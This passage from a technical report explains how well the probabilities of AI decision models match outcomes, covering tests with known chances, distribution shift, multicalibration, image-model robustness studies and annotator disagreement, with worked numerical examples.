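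Finally, exam questions resemble the material that developers train models on. A developer can reward right answers automatically only if a program can check them, so problems with an answer key are convenient for training. Zhu and colleagues modelled about 6,700 of their synthetic training examples on the types of ability in a public benchmark, then tested their models on that benchmark, and they warn that the results are not independent evidence. They kept the 96 known-chance cases out of training, but similar puzzles may still have been in the training data. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports 41,500 responses from Jev, collected to test whether it performs well beyond very familiar formulations. The emails in a firm's inbox are unlikely to be as familiar to a model as exam questions are.

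Removing any of these features adds a way for a model's probabilities to be wrong and doesn't seem to make anything easier. A model that is calibrated on a task without these features should therefore also be calibrated on a well-defined one, but being calibrated on the well-defined task doesn't imply being calibrated on the other.

### How much should a pass or a failure count?

Bayes' rule turns this argument into numbers. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 0.30 probability that a model is calibrated on its support messages. It expects a model that is calibrated there to pass an easy test with probability 0.95, and one that isn't to pass with probability 0.70. (All these figures are invented.) Then

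P(calibrated | pass) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.775 ≈ 0.37

P(calibrated | fail) = (0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.015 / 0.225 ≈ 0.07

A pass raises the firm's probability that the model is calibrated only from 0.30 to 0.37, because most miscalibrated models also pass. A failure lowers that probability to 0.07, because calibrated models almost never fail.

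Even if easy tests were independent, a model would have to pass ten in a row to raise the probability that it is calibrated from 0.30 to 0.90. They aren't independent, because a model that does well on one exam will probably do well on the next for the same reasons, so each extra pass adds even less. A test on the firm's own labelled messages gives much stronger evidence. If a calibrated model passes that test with probability 0.90 and a miscalibrated one with probability 0.20, a single pass raises the probability of calibration from 0.30 to 0.66.

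The result for a failure depends heavily on the 0.95 figure, which is right only if almost any model calibrated on real work can also handle exams and dice. Tests of Jev on both kinds of problem suggest this figure is too high, at least for dice.

### Dice, coins and marbles

Islam quotes a test from a GitHub issue in which Jev had to choose the result of a fair die in each of 400 trials. Jev chose face 1 every time, with a mean probability of 82.9%, and was right 19.0% of the time.

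The 82.9% is wrong and should be 16.7%, but choosing face 1 is not a mistake, since every face is equally likely. The tester learns almost nothing new from the observed accuracy, which corresponds to 76 ones in 400 rolls. A fair die gives 67 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 76 is an unsurprising result. The 400 trials also provide much less information than 400 different questions would, because they all pose the same problem.

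Molas cites posts on X in which Jev gives a fair coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads. Molas considers this worse than miscalibration caused by unfamiliar data, because the prompt already contains the true probability.

These are isolated examples, but Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, tested Jev on 365 items with known probabilities, based on 92 problems. Some items state the probability outright, while others give counts or require Bayes' rule. Porcedda posed each item ten times in each of Jev's three question types and averaged the probabilities. Jev's probabilities were off by an average of 24 percentage points when it had to choose between "True" and "False", compared with 8 points when it answered a yes/no question about the same event and 11 when it used a ten-level scale. So the failure on the die may have as much to do with the question type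 as with the model's grasp of chance.

On the True/False choices, Jev gave "True" too high a probability, especially when the event was at least as likely as not. Porcedda's fitted curve maps a 50% chance to about 0.76 and a 20% chance to about 0.30. Porcedda suggests that Jev internally reserves some probability for a third answer, "uncertain", and that this share disappears when the output has to be either "True" or "False". The curve based on this idea fits fairly well, but that doesn't show that this happens inside the model.

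Language models have made similar mistakes. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model's probabilities match the numbers in its prompt. In an example from Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), someone draws a marble without looking from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, which would be excellent if the question were which colour is more likely. Perhaps the model treated a problem with a known chance as one with a known answer. That can't explain the mistake with the die, though, because no face is more likely than the others.

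Jev's results suggest that failure on well-defined problems does not reliably predict failure on real tasks. Jev was badly overconfident on such problems, but Rafe and Das found it mildly underconfident on Texas police crash reports, according to Islam. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* found that its probabilities for choices among options, the question type that did worst in Porcedda's test, were well calibrated overall on the paper's 22 datasets, although confidence exceeded accuracy on 20 of them.

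A firm using the figures above would have lowered its probability that the model is calibrated on real tasks to 0.07 after seeing the die test, which now looks too pessimistic. Suppose instead that a model calibrated on real tasks passes a known-chance test with probability 0.60, and any other model passes with probability 0.50. A pass then raises the firm's probability from 0.30 to only 0.34, and a failure lowers it to only 0.26. One model isn't enough to establish the right pass rates, but it shows that failing an easy test isn't always as strong evidence against a model as it seems.

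### Repeating odds and judging one's own errors

This is probably because the two tasks require different abilities. A model can find the odds for a die in a text or work them out, but for a support message it has to estimate how often it is wrong about similar messages.

Either ability can exist without the other. A short program that finds the numbers in a prompt and does the arithmetic could return perfect probabilities for every item in Porcedda's test, but it couldn't classify a support message. A classifier can learn to return 0.8 for a certain kind of message because 80% of the similar messages in its training data were technical, without ever having to read a probability in a text and repeat it. The training data for Zhu and colleagues' models contain 23,500 decisions, each with a single right answer as its target. Such data do little to teach a model that some questions have six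 equally good answers.

The abilities may still share some weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues fitted a temperature of 1.99 on separate data and applied it to their largest model. The model's calibration error fell from 0.213 to 0.089 on the known-chance cases, and from 0.133 to 0.065 on 111 hard benchmark questions. Because the same correction helped on both, a known-chance test can reveal a general tendency to be too extreme. But the benchmark questions were also well defined, so this doesn't show that the correction would work on a support inbox. It also made one known-chance answer worse. In the three-door puzzle, it moved the probability of the other closed door from 0.65 to 0.58, when the correct value is 0.67.

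Correcting a model using problems whose probabilities are known is therefore risky. Porcedda reverses the fitted curve to adjust Jev's True/False probabilities, which cuts their average error on the test items from 24 points to 12. Porcedda then applies the adjustment to example decisions, such as whether to approve a transaction or mark an e-mail as spam. An output of 0.632 becomes 0.400, so software that would have marked the e-mail as spam now lets it through. The adjustment suits events whose odds are in the prompt, but nobody has shown that 40% of the e-mails to which Jev gives 0.632 are spam. A firm would need labelled e-mails to find out.

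### Trivia questions and randomly chosen cities

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they tested people's calibration. By the 1980s, many experiments had found that people who were 90% sure of their answers to trivia questions were right much less often than that. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, suspected that the questions partly caused this overconfidence.

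The researchers gave German students two sets of questions, each with two possible answers, and asked how confident they were in each answer. One set consisted of general knowledge questions of the kind used in earlier studies. The other asked which of two cities was larger, using all 300 possible pairs of 25 cities drawn at random from the West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The students were overconfident on the general knowledge questions, with an average confidence of about 67% but only about 53% of answers correct. On the city questions they were almost perfectly calibrated, with both figures close to 71%.

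Gigerenzer and colleagues explained this by the clues people use. Someone who doesn't know the populations of two cities might pick the one with a football team in the top division. Suppose this clue is right for 80 of 100 random pairs, and the person has learned from experience to be 80% confident in it. A quiz author then drops half of those 80 pairs as too obvious. The clue is now right for 40 of the remaining 60 pairs, or 67%, so the person is overconfident by 13 points on the quiz, even though their confidence is right for random pairs.

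Selecting problems with clear answers can also overstate a model's accuracy. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to its answers on 100 messages and gets 80 right. A tester then removes 20 messages whose labels people dispute, 12 of which the model got wrong. The model is right on 72 of the remaining 80, or 90%, so it looks underconfident on the benchmark. If the tester corrected this by raising its outputs from 0.8 to 0.9, the model would be overconfident on the firm's actual messages.

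Other psychologists disputed that selection was the whole explanation. Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, asked people to compare randomly chosen pairs of American states. Asked which state had the higher high school graduation rate, people were about 66% confident but right only half the time. Griffin and Tversky attributed this overconfidence, which random sampling had not removed, to the difficulty of the questions. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, later reviewed 130 sets of results and found average overconfidence of about 9 percentage points on selected questions and about 1 point on representative samples. Differences in difficulty did not account for the gap. So the choice of questions probably explains much of the overconfidence in the early studies, though random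 sampling doesn't guarantee calibration on every topic.

People select the questions in a benchmark for a decision model. If they choose questions because they are tricky or because they have clear answers, the model's results may differ from its results on a random sample of a firm's messages.

### Three meanings of "calibrated"

A developer who calls a model calibrated can be referring to how it was trained, to a test result, or to the user's own cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) discusses all three, and it helps to distinguish them.

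A claim about training means the developer used an objective that rewards honest probabilities, such as a proper scoring rule. TypeSafe calls its method for Jev "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions". Rewarding honest probabilities doesn't guarantee that training produces them, or that they suit cases unlike those in the training data, so Roitman goes too far in writing that models trained this way produce calibrated probabilities "by construction". The model that gave one face of a die a probability of 82.9% was trained with this aim.

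A test result describes how well stated probabilities matched outcomes on particular data that the developer kept out of training. Roitman's definition of a decision model treats calibration as an "evaluated property", so a badly calibrated model still counts as a decision model. A test result also depends on what the tester compares the probabilities with. According to Islam, TypeSafe's launch post used the predictions of the largest external models as reference probabilities. A model can do well on that comparison by agreeing with those models even where they are wrong.

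A firm needs probabilities that match outcomes on the cases it actually handles. Roitman warns that even a well-trained model can become miscalibrated when the data change. The guide also states that models trained with Jev's method stay calibrated through such changes "within the scope of their training". A firm can't tell from this whether its own messages fall within that scope, so it would still have to check the model's probabilities on those messages.

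### What known answers and known odds are good for

The great advantage of known-chance tests is that the correct probabilities are known exactly. Zhu and colleagues wrote a program that calculates them as fractions for each of their 96 cases, so there are no labels to dispute and no sampling error in the reference. One output is enough to reveal an error like the one on the coin, whereas on real messages, estimating the true frequency with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points would take about 400 labelled cases with outputs near 0.5.

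Exact odds also let us calculate how much of a model's penalty was avoidable, which we can't do for a support message because nobody knows the best possible score. In the three-door puzzle, the best possible expected Brier score, summed over both doors, is 0.444. Jev gave the doors probabilities of 0.18 and 0.82, for an expected score of 0.491. A model that was certain of the likelier door would select the same door as Jev but have an expected score of 0.667.

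The tester still has to compare the stated probabilities with the true ones. Zhu and colleagues instead calculated Jev's expected calibration error from its separate "confidence" field. In the three-door puzzle, this field was 0.63, close to the true chance of 0.67, but Jev gave the selected door a probability of 0.82. According to *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, the field is 0 when the probabilities are evenly split, so a perfect response to a fair coin, 0.5 for each side, would count as an error of 0.5. This makes Jev's reported error of 0.130 hard to interpret. The Brier scores that Zhu and colleagues report are a better basis for comparison because they use the probabilities themselves.

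Known-answer and known-chance tests are also cheap. Islam paid $0.094 to run 1,232 messages through Jev, so a hundred short problems would cost less than a cent. Labels are usually the expensive part of a calibration test, but these problems come with them. A firm can afford to repeat the test whenever the developer releases a new version.

Both kinds of test are good at finding gross faults, such as software that reads the wrong field or a question type that behaves differently from the others. They also make it easy to change one thing at a time. For example, Zhu and colleagues presented every case with its options in the original order and again in reverse, which leaves the correct probabilities unchanged. Doing the same with the die would show whether Jev favours the number 1 or whichever face is listed first.

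## What happens to calibration when the data change?

A firm launches a product, raises its prices or starts selling in another country, and next month's support messages differ from the ones on which it tested its model. A difference between the data a developer or tester used and the data a model meets in practice is a distribution shift. Its effect on calibration depends on what has changed:

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
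|---|---|---|
| New mix of inputs (covariate shift) | How common each kind of message is | How often each kind of message is technical |
| New base rates (label shift) | How common technical messages are | What technical messages look like, and what the others look like |
| Changed relation between input and label (concept drift) | How often a given kind of message is technical | Possibly everything about the messages themselves |

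A user who tests a model only once will miss all of these changes. The blog post *calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024) suggests that this is still common in fields like medicine, where developers may check calibration before experts start using a model and only occasionally, if at all, afterwards.

### A new mix of inputs

Suppose half of a firm's messages contain an error code. Of those, 90% are technical, compared with 50% of the rest. A model that ignores error codes gives every message a 0.7 probability of being technical. It is calibrated, because 70% of all messages are technical.

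Then the mix changes, and only 10% of the messages quote a code. If the rates for the two kinds of message stay at 90% and 50%, the share of technical messages falls to

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54

The model still returns 0.7, which is now 16 percentage points too high. A model that returned 0.9 for messages with a code and 0.5 for the rest would still be calibrated.

Before the change, both models had a calibration error of zero, so no calibration test on the old messages could have distinguished them. Their Brier scores did differ, at 0.21 for the model that always returned 0.7 and 0.17 for the other. But a tester who had only the first model would not have known that a score of 0.17 was possible.

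The better model returned the true conditional probability, P(Y = 1 | x), which is the share of technical messages among all messages with the same features x. Changing the mix of inputs doesn't change these probabilities, so a model that returns them stays calibrated on any mix. A model that is only calibrated on the original mix may give the same probability to different kinds of message. The right value for that probability depends on how common each kind is, so a new mix can make it wrong.

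The better model can also become miscalibrated when the mix of messages changes. Its 0.5 for messages without a code might be an average of 0.7 for long messages and 0.3 for short ones, in which case a larger share of short messages would make it overconfident about "technical". A model is sure to stay calibrated on every mix only if it gives the true probability for every distinguishable kind of message. A model that gets every known-chance problem right will be calibrated on any mix of those problems, but that doesn't show whether it will be calibrated on support messages.

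ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* argues that a calibrated model gives reliable estimates of average losses, even if it isn't useful for deciding individual cases. On the old messages, the model that always returns 0.7 correctly predicts that sending everything to the technical team would misroute 30% of the mail. After the change, the model still predicts 30% but the true figure is 46%, so even its estimate of the average loss is wrong.

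### New base rates

Now suppose that technical messages become rarer but read just as they did before, and so do all the others. Let π be the old base rate of technical messages and π′ the new one. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x) = [P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0)] × π / (1 − π)

The ratio in square brackets compares how often technical and other messages have the features x. It stays the same by assumption, so dividing the equation for the new base rate by the one for the old base rate removes it:

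new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

A probability of 0.70 that was calibrated when half the messages were technical has odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. If the base rate falls to 5%, the correction factor is (0.05/0.95)/(0.50/0.50), or 0.053. Multiplying the odds by this factor gives 0.123, which is a probability of 0.11, so about 11 of every 100 messages for which the model returns 0.70 are now technical. The model would have to return about 0.98 for a message to have a 70% chance of being technical.

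The categories that firms most want to find, such as fraud or threats, are often rare, while a test set may contain equal numbers of each class. A model that is perfectly calibrated on the balanced test can therefore badly overestimate the probability of the rare class on real data.

The correction works for any calibrated model, even one that ignores useful features. If the messages in each class look the same as before, the model's outputs for each class have the same distribution as before, so the output can replace x in the derivation. No such formula exists when the mix of inputs changes, because the right correction then depends on which kinds of message the model has averaged together.

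With more than two options, the user multiplies each probability by the ratio of the option's new share to its old share, then rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose the Stripe message's probabilities of 0.840 for technical, 0.159 for billing and 0.001 for sales were calibrated at a firm whose three teams get equal shares of the mail. At a firm where 20% of messages are technical, 70% billing and 10% sales, they should be about 0.60, 0.40 and 0.0004.

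A firm can sometimes estimate its new base rate without labelling anything. In the report's first example of two firms, the model returned 0.8 for 40% of technical messages and 10% of billing ones. If a firm with 2,000 messages gets this output for 350 of them, or 17.5%, then

0.175 = 0.40π′ + 0.10(1 − π′)

and π′ is 0.25, which is the right answer in that example.

Both the estimate and the correction fail if the messages in a class start to look different. Suppose a payment company begins to block the crudest fraud before it reaches the classifier. The remaining fraud is rarer, but it also looks more like ordinary business, and the formula accounts only for the change in frequency.

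### A changed relation between input and label

Suppose the firm decides that failed payment integrations should go to the billing team. The next customer who can't connect to Stripe sends the same message as the last one, and the model still returns 0.84 for "technical", but the correct label is now "billing". Since the messages haven't changed, no analysis of unlabelled messages can reveal the problem.

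A changed relation can also look like a new mix. At the firm where the share of messages with an error code fell from 50% to 10%, the cause could have been an app update that hides most codes from customers. In that case, 40 of every 100 messages would have quoted a code before the update but no longer do. Of these 40, 90% are still technical, which makes 36, and so are 25 of the 50 that never had a code. Of the 90 messages without a code, 61 are therefore technical, or 68%, up from 50% before the update.

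The more detailed model, which returns 0.5 for messages without a code, is now 18 points too low on most of the mail. The crude model, which returns 0.7 for everything, is still calibrated because 70% of all messages are technical. The crude model becomes miscalibrated if error codes become rare because customers ask about different things, and the more detailed model does if the app hides the codes. In both cases the firm sees the share of messages with codes drop from 50% to 10%, so it needs fresh labels to tell which change occurred.

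### Can one model be calibrated for two firms?

Jev gives every customer the same probability for the same text, so Molas concludes that its probabilities can't be calibrated for all customers, even if TypeSafe trained it to be perfectly calibrated on its own data.

The strength of this argument depends on how the customers differ. Suppose half of a software company's messages are technical, compared with 5% of an insurer's, and technical messages read the same at both. As calculated above, a message with a 0.70 chance of being technical at the software company has a 0.11 chance at the insurer. A model that gives the message the same probability at both companies must be wrong for at least one of them. The same problem arises if the companies define "technical" differently.

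One model can still be calibrated for both companies if they differ only in their mix of messages, because a model that returns the true conditional probabilities is calibrated for any mix. In practice, though, two companies will rarely differ only in their mix.

The simplest reply to Molas is that the firms can send different inputs. Jev accepts named fields as well as text, so the insurer could state what business it is in and that 5% of its messages are technical. The model could then return a different probability, but not necessarily the right one. Getting from 0.70 to 0.11 takes Bayes' rule, and Jev made sizeable errors on Porcedda's test, which included some items that required Bayes' rule. A firm that knows its base rate is probably better off doing the calculation itself. Context seems more useful for information that a simple formula can't include, such as a rule that failed integrations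 go to billing.

Molas recommends treating Jev's outputs as scores, which rank cases well, and fitting Platt scaling to a few hundred of the firm's own labelled cases. For the insurer, this would make the same odds correction and also fix errors that the formula doesn't correct, but it would work only until the insurer's messages change again.

### Calibration on many groups at once

Another reply is to require calibration on groups within the population as well as on the whole. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated, within some tolerance, on every group in a chosen collection. The motive was fairness. A model that gives everyone a probability of 1/2 can be calibrated on the whole population even if the outcome is much more common in one group than in another. Requiring calibration on each group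 rules this out.

Multicalibration also protects against some new mixes of inputs. Suppose a model is calibrated both on messages with an error code and on messages without one. Among the messages for which it returns 0.7, 70% are technical in each group, so 70% are technical in any mixture of the two. The crude model from the earlier example fails this requirement, because its 0.7 is wrong for both groups. (The argument assumes that the messages within each group stay the same.)

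The groups in multicalibration can overlap, as messages in Spanish and messages about refunds do. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) contrasts multicalibration with ordinary calibration, which guarantees only that probabilities are right on average over the whole population. It also describes a weaker requirement, multiaccuracy, under which a model's average prediction in each group must match the group's average outcome. If the true rate is 0.6 in both halves of a group, a model could meet this requirement by returning 0.8 for one half and 0.4 for the other. That model would not be multicalibrated, because neither 0.8 nor 0.4 matches the observed frequency.

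*Clustered Calibration* (2025) points out that multicalibration can overlook groups that nobody listed in advance. A firm that had never thought about error codes, for example, would not have listed them. The paper looks for further groups in how the model represents its inputs.

The model must also be able to recognise the groups from its input. If nothing in a message shows whether it came from the software company or the insurer, no training method can calibrate the model for both. So multicalibration resolves Molas's objection only if the firms also supply some context.

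### Damaged photographs

Most experiments on how calibration changes with the data use images, because a tester can blur a photograph or add noise to it without having to label it again. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied 16 kinds of damage, at five intensities each, to photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also tested predictions of clicks on adverts, using data from the advertising company Criteo, and simulated change by replacing some of the values with random ones.

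They compared an ordinary network with the same network after temperature scaling on undamaged data, and with an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten networks that started training from different random values. These are the median ECEs over the altered versions of each dataset:

| Data | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
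| ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Criteo | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

Accuracy and calibration got worse as the damage increased, whichever method Ovadia and colleagues used. On photographs, temperature scaling still helped even though they had fitted it to clean images, but it helped much less when the damage was severe. In the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 tests, the ECE was at least 0.180 after temperature scaling, compared with at least 0.110 for the ensemble. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made both the ECE and the Brier score worse.

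Ensembles performed best overall when the data changed, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. But ensembles did not solve the problem of inputs that belong to none of the known classes. In a test on DNA sequences, networks trained to recognise ten classes of bacteria were also given sequences from 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right.

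### Newer models held up better

The image networks in that study had an older, convolutional design, which processes an image by combining information from small patches. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested 180 models from 16 families, including two newer, non-convolutional designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer. On increasingly damaged ImageNet photographs, the calibration of these two designs worsened more slowly than that of the others. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean photographs but better calibrated on badly damaged ones.

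The researchers also tested the models on three collections of undamaged images that differ from ImageNet: new photographs chosen by the same procedure, drawings and other artistic versions of the same objects, and photographs chosen because an older network had misclassified them. The models with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also had the best combinations on these collections. OpenAI's CLIP, which like a decision model chooses among category names without training on the task, was well calibrated for its accuracy.

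This seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues, who found that better calibration on ordinary test data usually didn't mean better calibration after a shift. But they mostly compared methods for improving the same network, while Minderer and colleagues compared different families of models. Calibration on ordinary test data may therefore help a buyer choose between models, even if it is a poor guide to whether a correction will still work when the data change.

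### Changes that happen in practice

Artificial damage may not resemble the changes that occur when models are in use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with more realistic shifts, such as assessing breast density on mammograms from a different scanner and identifying animals in pictures from wildlife cameras at new locations. In four of the tasks the base rates also changed, but something else always changed too, so we can't tell from the results how much of the error came from the change in base rates.

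Several fairly simple measures improved calibration on the shifted data. Classifiers built on foundation models, which are networks already trained on very large and varied collections of data, were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, on both shifted and familiar data. In a further comparison, this advantage came from the earlier training and not from the models' size. Ensembles of only three classifiers also improved calibration, and ensembles built on foundation models were the best calibrated.

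Adding irrelevant pictures to the data used to fit the temperature also helped single classifiers. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary images. No category fits such a picture, so including them probably pushes the correction towards lower confidence, which suits data on which the classifier makes more mistakes. However, the texture pictures worsened calibration on familiar data in several of the tasks. With ensembles, they often worsened it on shifted data as well.

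### When recalibration makes things worse

The networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, but its underconfidence gave it an ECE of 0.094. A Vision Transformer was right less often (81.8%) but had a lower ECE (0.038).

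The newer models' underconfidence helped when the data changed. On the newly collected ImageNet photographs, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. To see why, suppose a model has an average confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.86 on familiar photographs. On harder photographs, its accuracy drops to 0.75 but its confidence only to 0.73, so the gap shrinks from 8 points to 2. If its user had first raised its confidence to 0.86 to match its accuracy on the familiar photographs, its confidence on the harder ones might be 0.81, making it overconfident by 6 points.

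At the two highest of five levels of damage, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no correction. More flexible corrections also raised it at these levels.

Recalibration still did well in many of the tests. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary photographs from 0.094 to 0.016 and worked well on newly collected photographs too. It improved the calibration of two older models, including the Vision Transformer, on both the new photographs and the deliberately difficult ones. After recalibration, the newer models had smaller calibration errors than the older ones, even when the shift was severe.

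But the newer models' advantage did not carry over to medical images. When Hekler and colleagues trained ConvNeXt and BEiT further on photographs of skin lesions and then damaged the test images, calibration error rose along with the error rate, as it had for older networks. They suspect that the robustness on ImageNet came from earlier training on vast amounts of similar data, so a firm with unusual data can't count on the same robustness.

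Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023) argue in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* that corrections fail because the right correction depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions and always gives a confidence of 0.9. If it is right 80% of the time, the right temperature is about 1.6. If it is right only 60% of the time on harder questions, the right temperature for those is about 5.4. A temperature of 1.6 would leave its confidence on the harder questions at 0.8, which is 20 points too high.

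Zou and colleagues took a network that classified about 79% of ImageNet photographs correctly and fitted corrections to its probabilities using easier and harder selections of photographs. The corrections worked well on ordinary test photographs when the selection was about as difficult as the test, and less well when it was much easier or harder. By the same reasoning, a temperature fitted on exam questions that a model usually gets right will be too low for support messages that it often gets wrong.

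Their remedy is to fit one correction on ordinary cases and another on a selection in which wrong answers outnumber right ones by ten to one. They then blend the two, giving the second more weight the further the model's average confidence on the new, unlabelled data falls below its average on the ordinary cases. This improved several existing methods in their tests without harming calibration on familiar data, but it relies on the model becoming less confident when it makes more mistakes.

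### Satellite images under cloud

Some models stay confident when the data change. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) studied 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for a simple classifier to use. Some had learned from satellite or aerial images, and most of the others from everyday photographs. On clear images from four datasets, both groups were well calibrated, with average expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.034 and 0.038.

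The researchers then added artificial clouds and their shadows to the images at five levels, covering from about a fifth of the image to all of it. At the third level, the encoders' average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. The average ECE rose to 0.400 for the encoders trained on satellite images and to 0.241 for those trained on everyday photographs. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clear images, did not lower either figure; they became 0.403 and 0.251. The method had worked on clear images, but those images contain no information about how cloud affects a classifier.

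Full cloud is an extreme case, because the image no longer shows the ground. The best a classifier can do is predict the base rates, with low confidence. Instead, accuracy averaged 15% at the highest cloud level, and the encoders' ECEs ranged from 0.32 to 0.82.

Some changes harmed calibration less. When Lehmann and colleagues imitated the blur from a satellite's motion, 13 of the 16 encoders still had an ECE below 0.2 at the third level. One encoder trained on everyday photographs had an ECE of only 0.09 under the third level of cloud. Ensembles reduced the ECE somewhat at that level. The researchers also tested a Gaussian process, a classifier that represents uncertainty about what it has learned. It roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but raised it on clear images from about 0.036 to 0.108.

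Results on clear images barely helped predict which encoder would be best calibrated under cloud. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.07 between clear images and the third level of cloud. About 64 of the 120 pairs of encoders were in the same order in both rankings, compared with the 60 expected by chance. This estimate is imprecise because there were only 16 encoders, but agreement with the clear-image ranking also faded under motion blur and sensor noise. Results at the third level of cloud were much more useful for predicting the ranking at the heavier fifth level, with a τ of 0.72. These findings are less hopeful than those of Minderer and colleagues, perhaps because the encoders' calibration on clear images was so similar.

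Many firms plan to handle a model's mistakes by sending its least confident answers to a person. Lehmann and colleagues tried this by setting aside the least confident 10% of answers. On clear images, this made the remaining answers more accurate, but the benefit shrank to almost nothing as the images became more damaged, because the classifiers were often confident when they were wrong. They suggest looking instead for signs of a shift in an encoder's internal representation of the image, which a firm can't do if it receives only probabilities from a decision model.

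## What does calibration mean when people disagree about the right label?

A customer writes to a firm: "It's been two weeks. Is my refund coming?" The firm asks 100 trained employees whether this is a complaint or a question, and 60 choose "complaint" while 40 choose "question". These shares are an estimate of the message's annotator distribution, which is the share of all qualified people who would choose each label.

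Suppose one model gives "complaint" a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.60. Most testers would take the majority label as correct, so Y is 1. A tester who compares the models with the annotator distribution is looking for a probability of 0.60 instead. The two targets give opposite rankings on the Brier score (for a yes/no question):

| Target | Model that returns 0.95 | Model that returns 0.60 |
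|---|---|---|
| Majority label | (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| Annotator distribution | (0.95 − 0.60)² = 0.1225 | (0.60 − 0.60)² = 0 |

If the tester instead scored both models against one randomly chosen employee's answer, the employees' disagreement would add 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to both penalties in the second row, so the difference would still be 0.1225.

Calibration can be defined for either target, because the definition only needs a value of Y for each case. Suppose employees split 60 to 40 on every message in a large group, with the majority choosing "complaint", and a model gives "complaint" a probability of 0.60 each time. If Y is the majority label, "complaint" is always correct, so the model is underconfident by 40 percentage points. If Y is the label of a randomly chosen employee, the same model is calibrated, and a model that returns 1 is overconfident by 40 points.

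*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues on these grounds that majority labels are the wrong reference for contested tasks. It uses ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people who decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For the pair "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" and "The woman is sewing", 35 annotators thought the second sentence followed, 34 saw a contradiction and 31 chose neither.

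Baan and colleagues scored an imaginary classifier that returns exactly the vote shares. Its ECE against the majority labels was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model they had trained for the task, even though the imaginary classifier always selected the majority label and RoBERTa did so 74% of the time. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the vote shares (half the sum of the absolute differences) fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and its probabilities matched the vote shares almost exactly on fewer items than before.

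### Why people give different labels

Some disagreement comes from annotators making mistakes. Suppose a message has one right label and each annotator independently misses it 10% of the time. The majority label of five annotators is then wrong less than 1% of the time. Adding annotators makes the majority label more reliable, but the vote shares still settle at 90 to 10 when they should be 100 to 0. Adding annotators also doesn't help if everyone misreads the instructions in the same way.

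Other disagreement arises because two careful employees may read the refund message differently, and would do so again next month. Adding annotators makes the estimate of this split more precise but doesn't remove the split. The standard error of a 60% share is 22 percentage points with five annotators and 5 percentage points with 100.

Disagreement can also come from the categories. BANKING77 contains 13,083 customer service queries in 77 categories, and *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020), which introduced the dataset, acknowledges that some of the categories partly overlap. *High-quality Conversational Systems* (2022) gives the example of a query labelled "topup_transfer_charge" that a classifier put under "transfer_fee_charged". It is unclear how the two differ, and a bank might handle the query correctly under either. If annotators pick between two such labels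 at random, a calibrated model gives each a probability of 0.5, even if nobody doubts what the customer needs. More annotators won't help, because the firm has to merge the categories or rewrite their descriptions, and add a category if some messages fit none.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators check their own work to separate mistakes from honest disagreement. They labelled 500 pairs from ChaosNLI and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still approved their own explanation.

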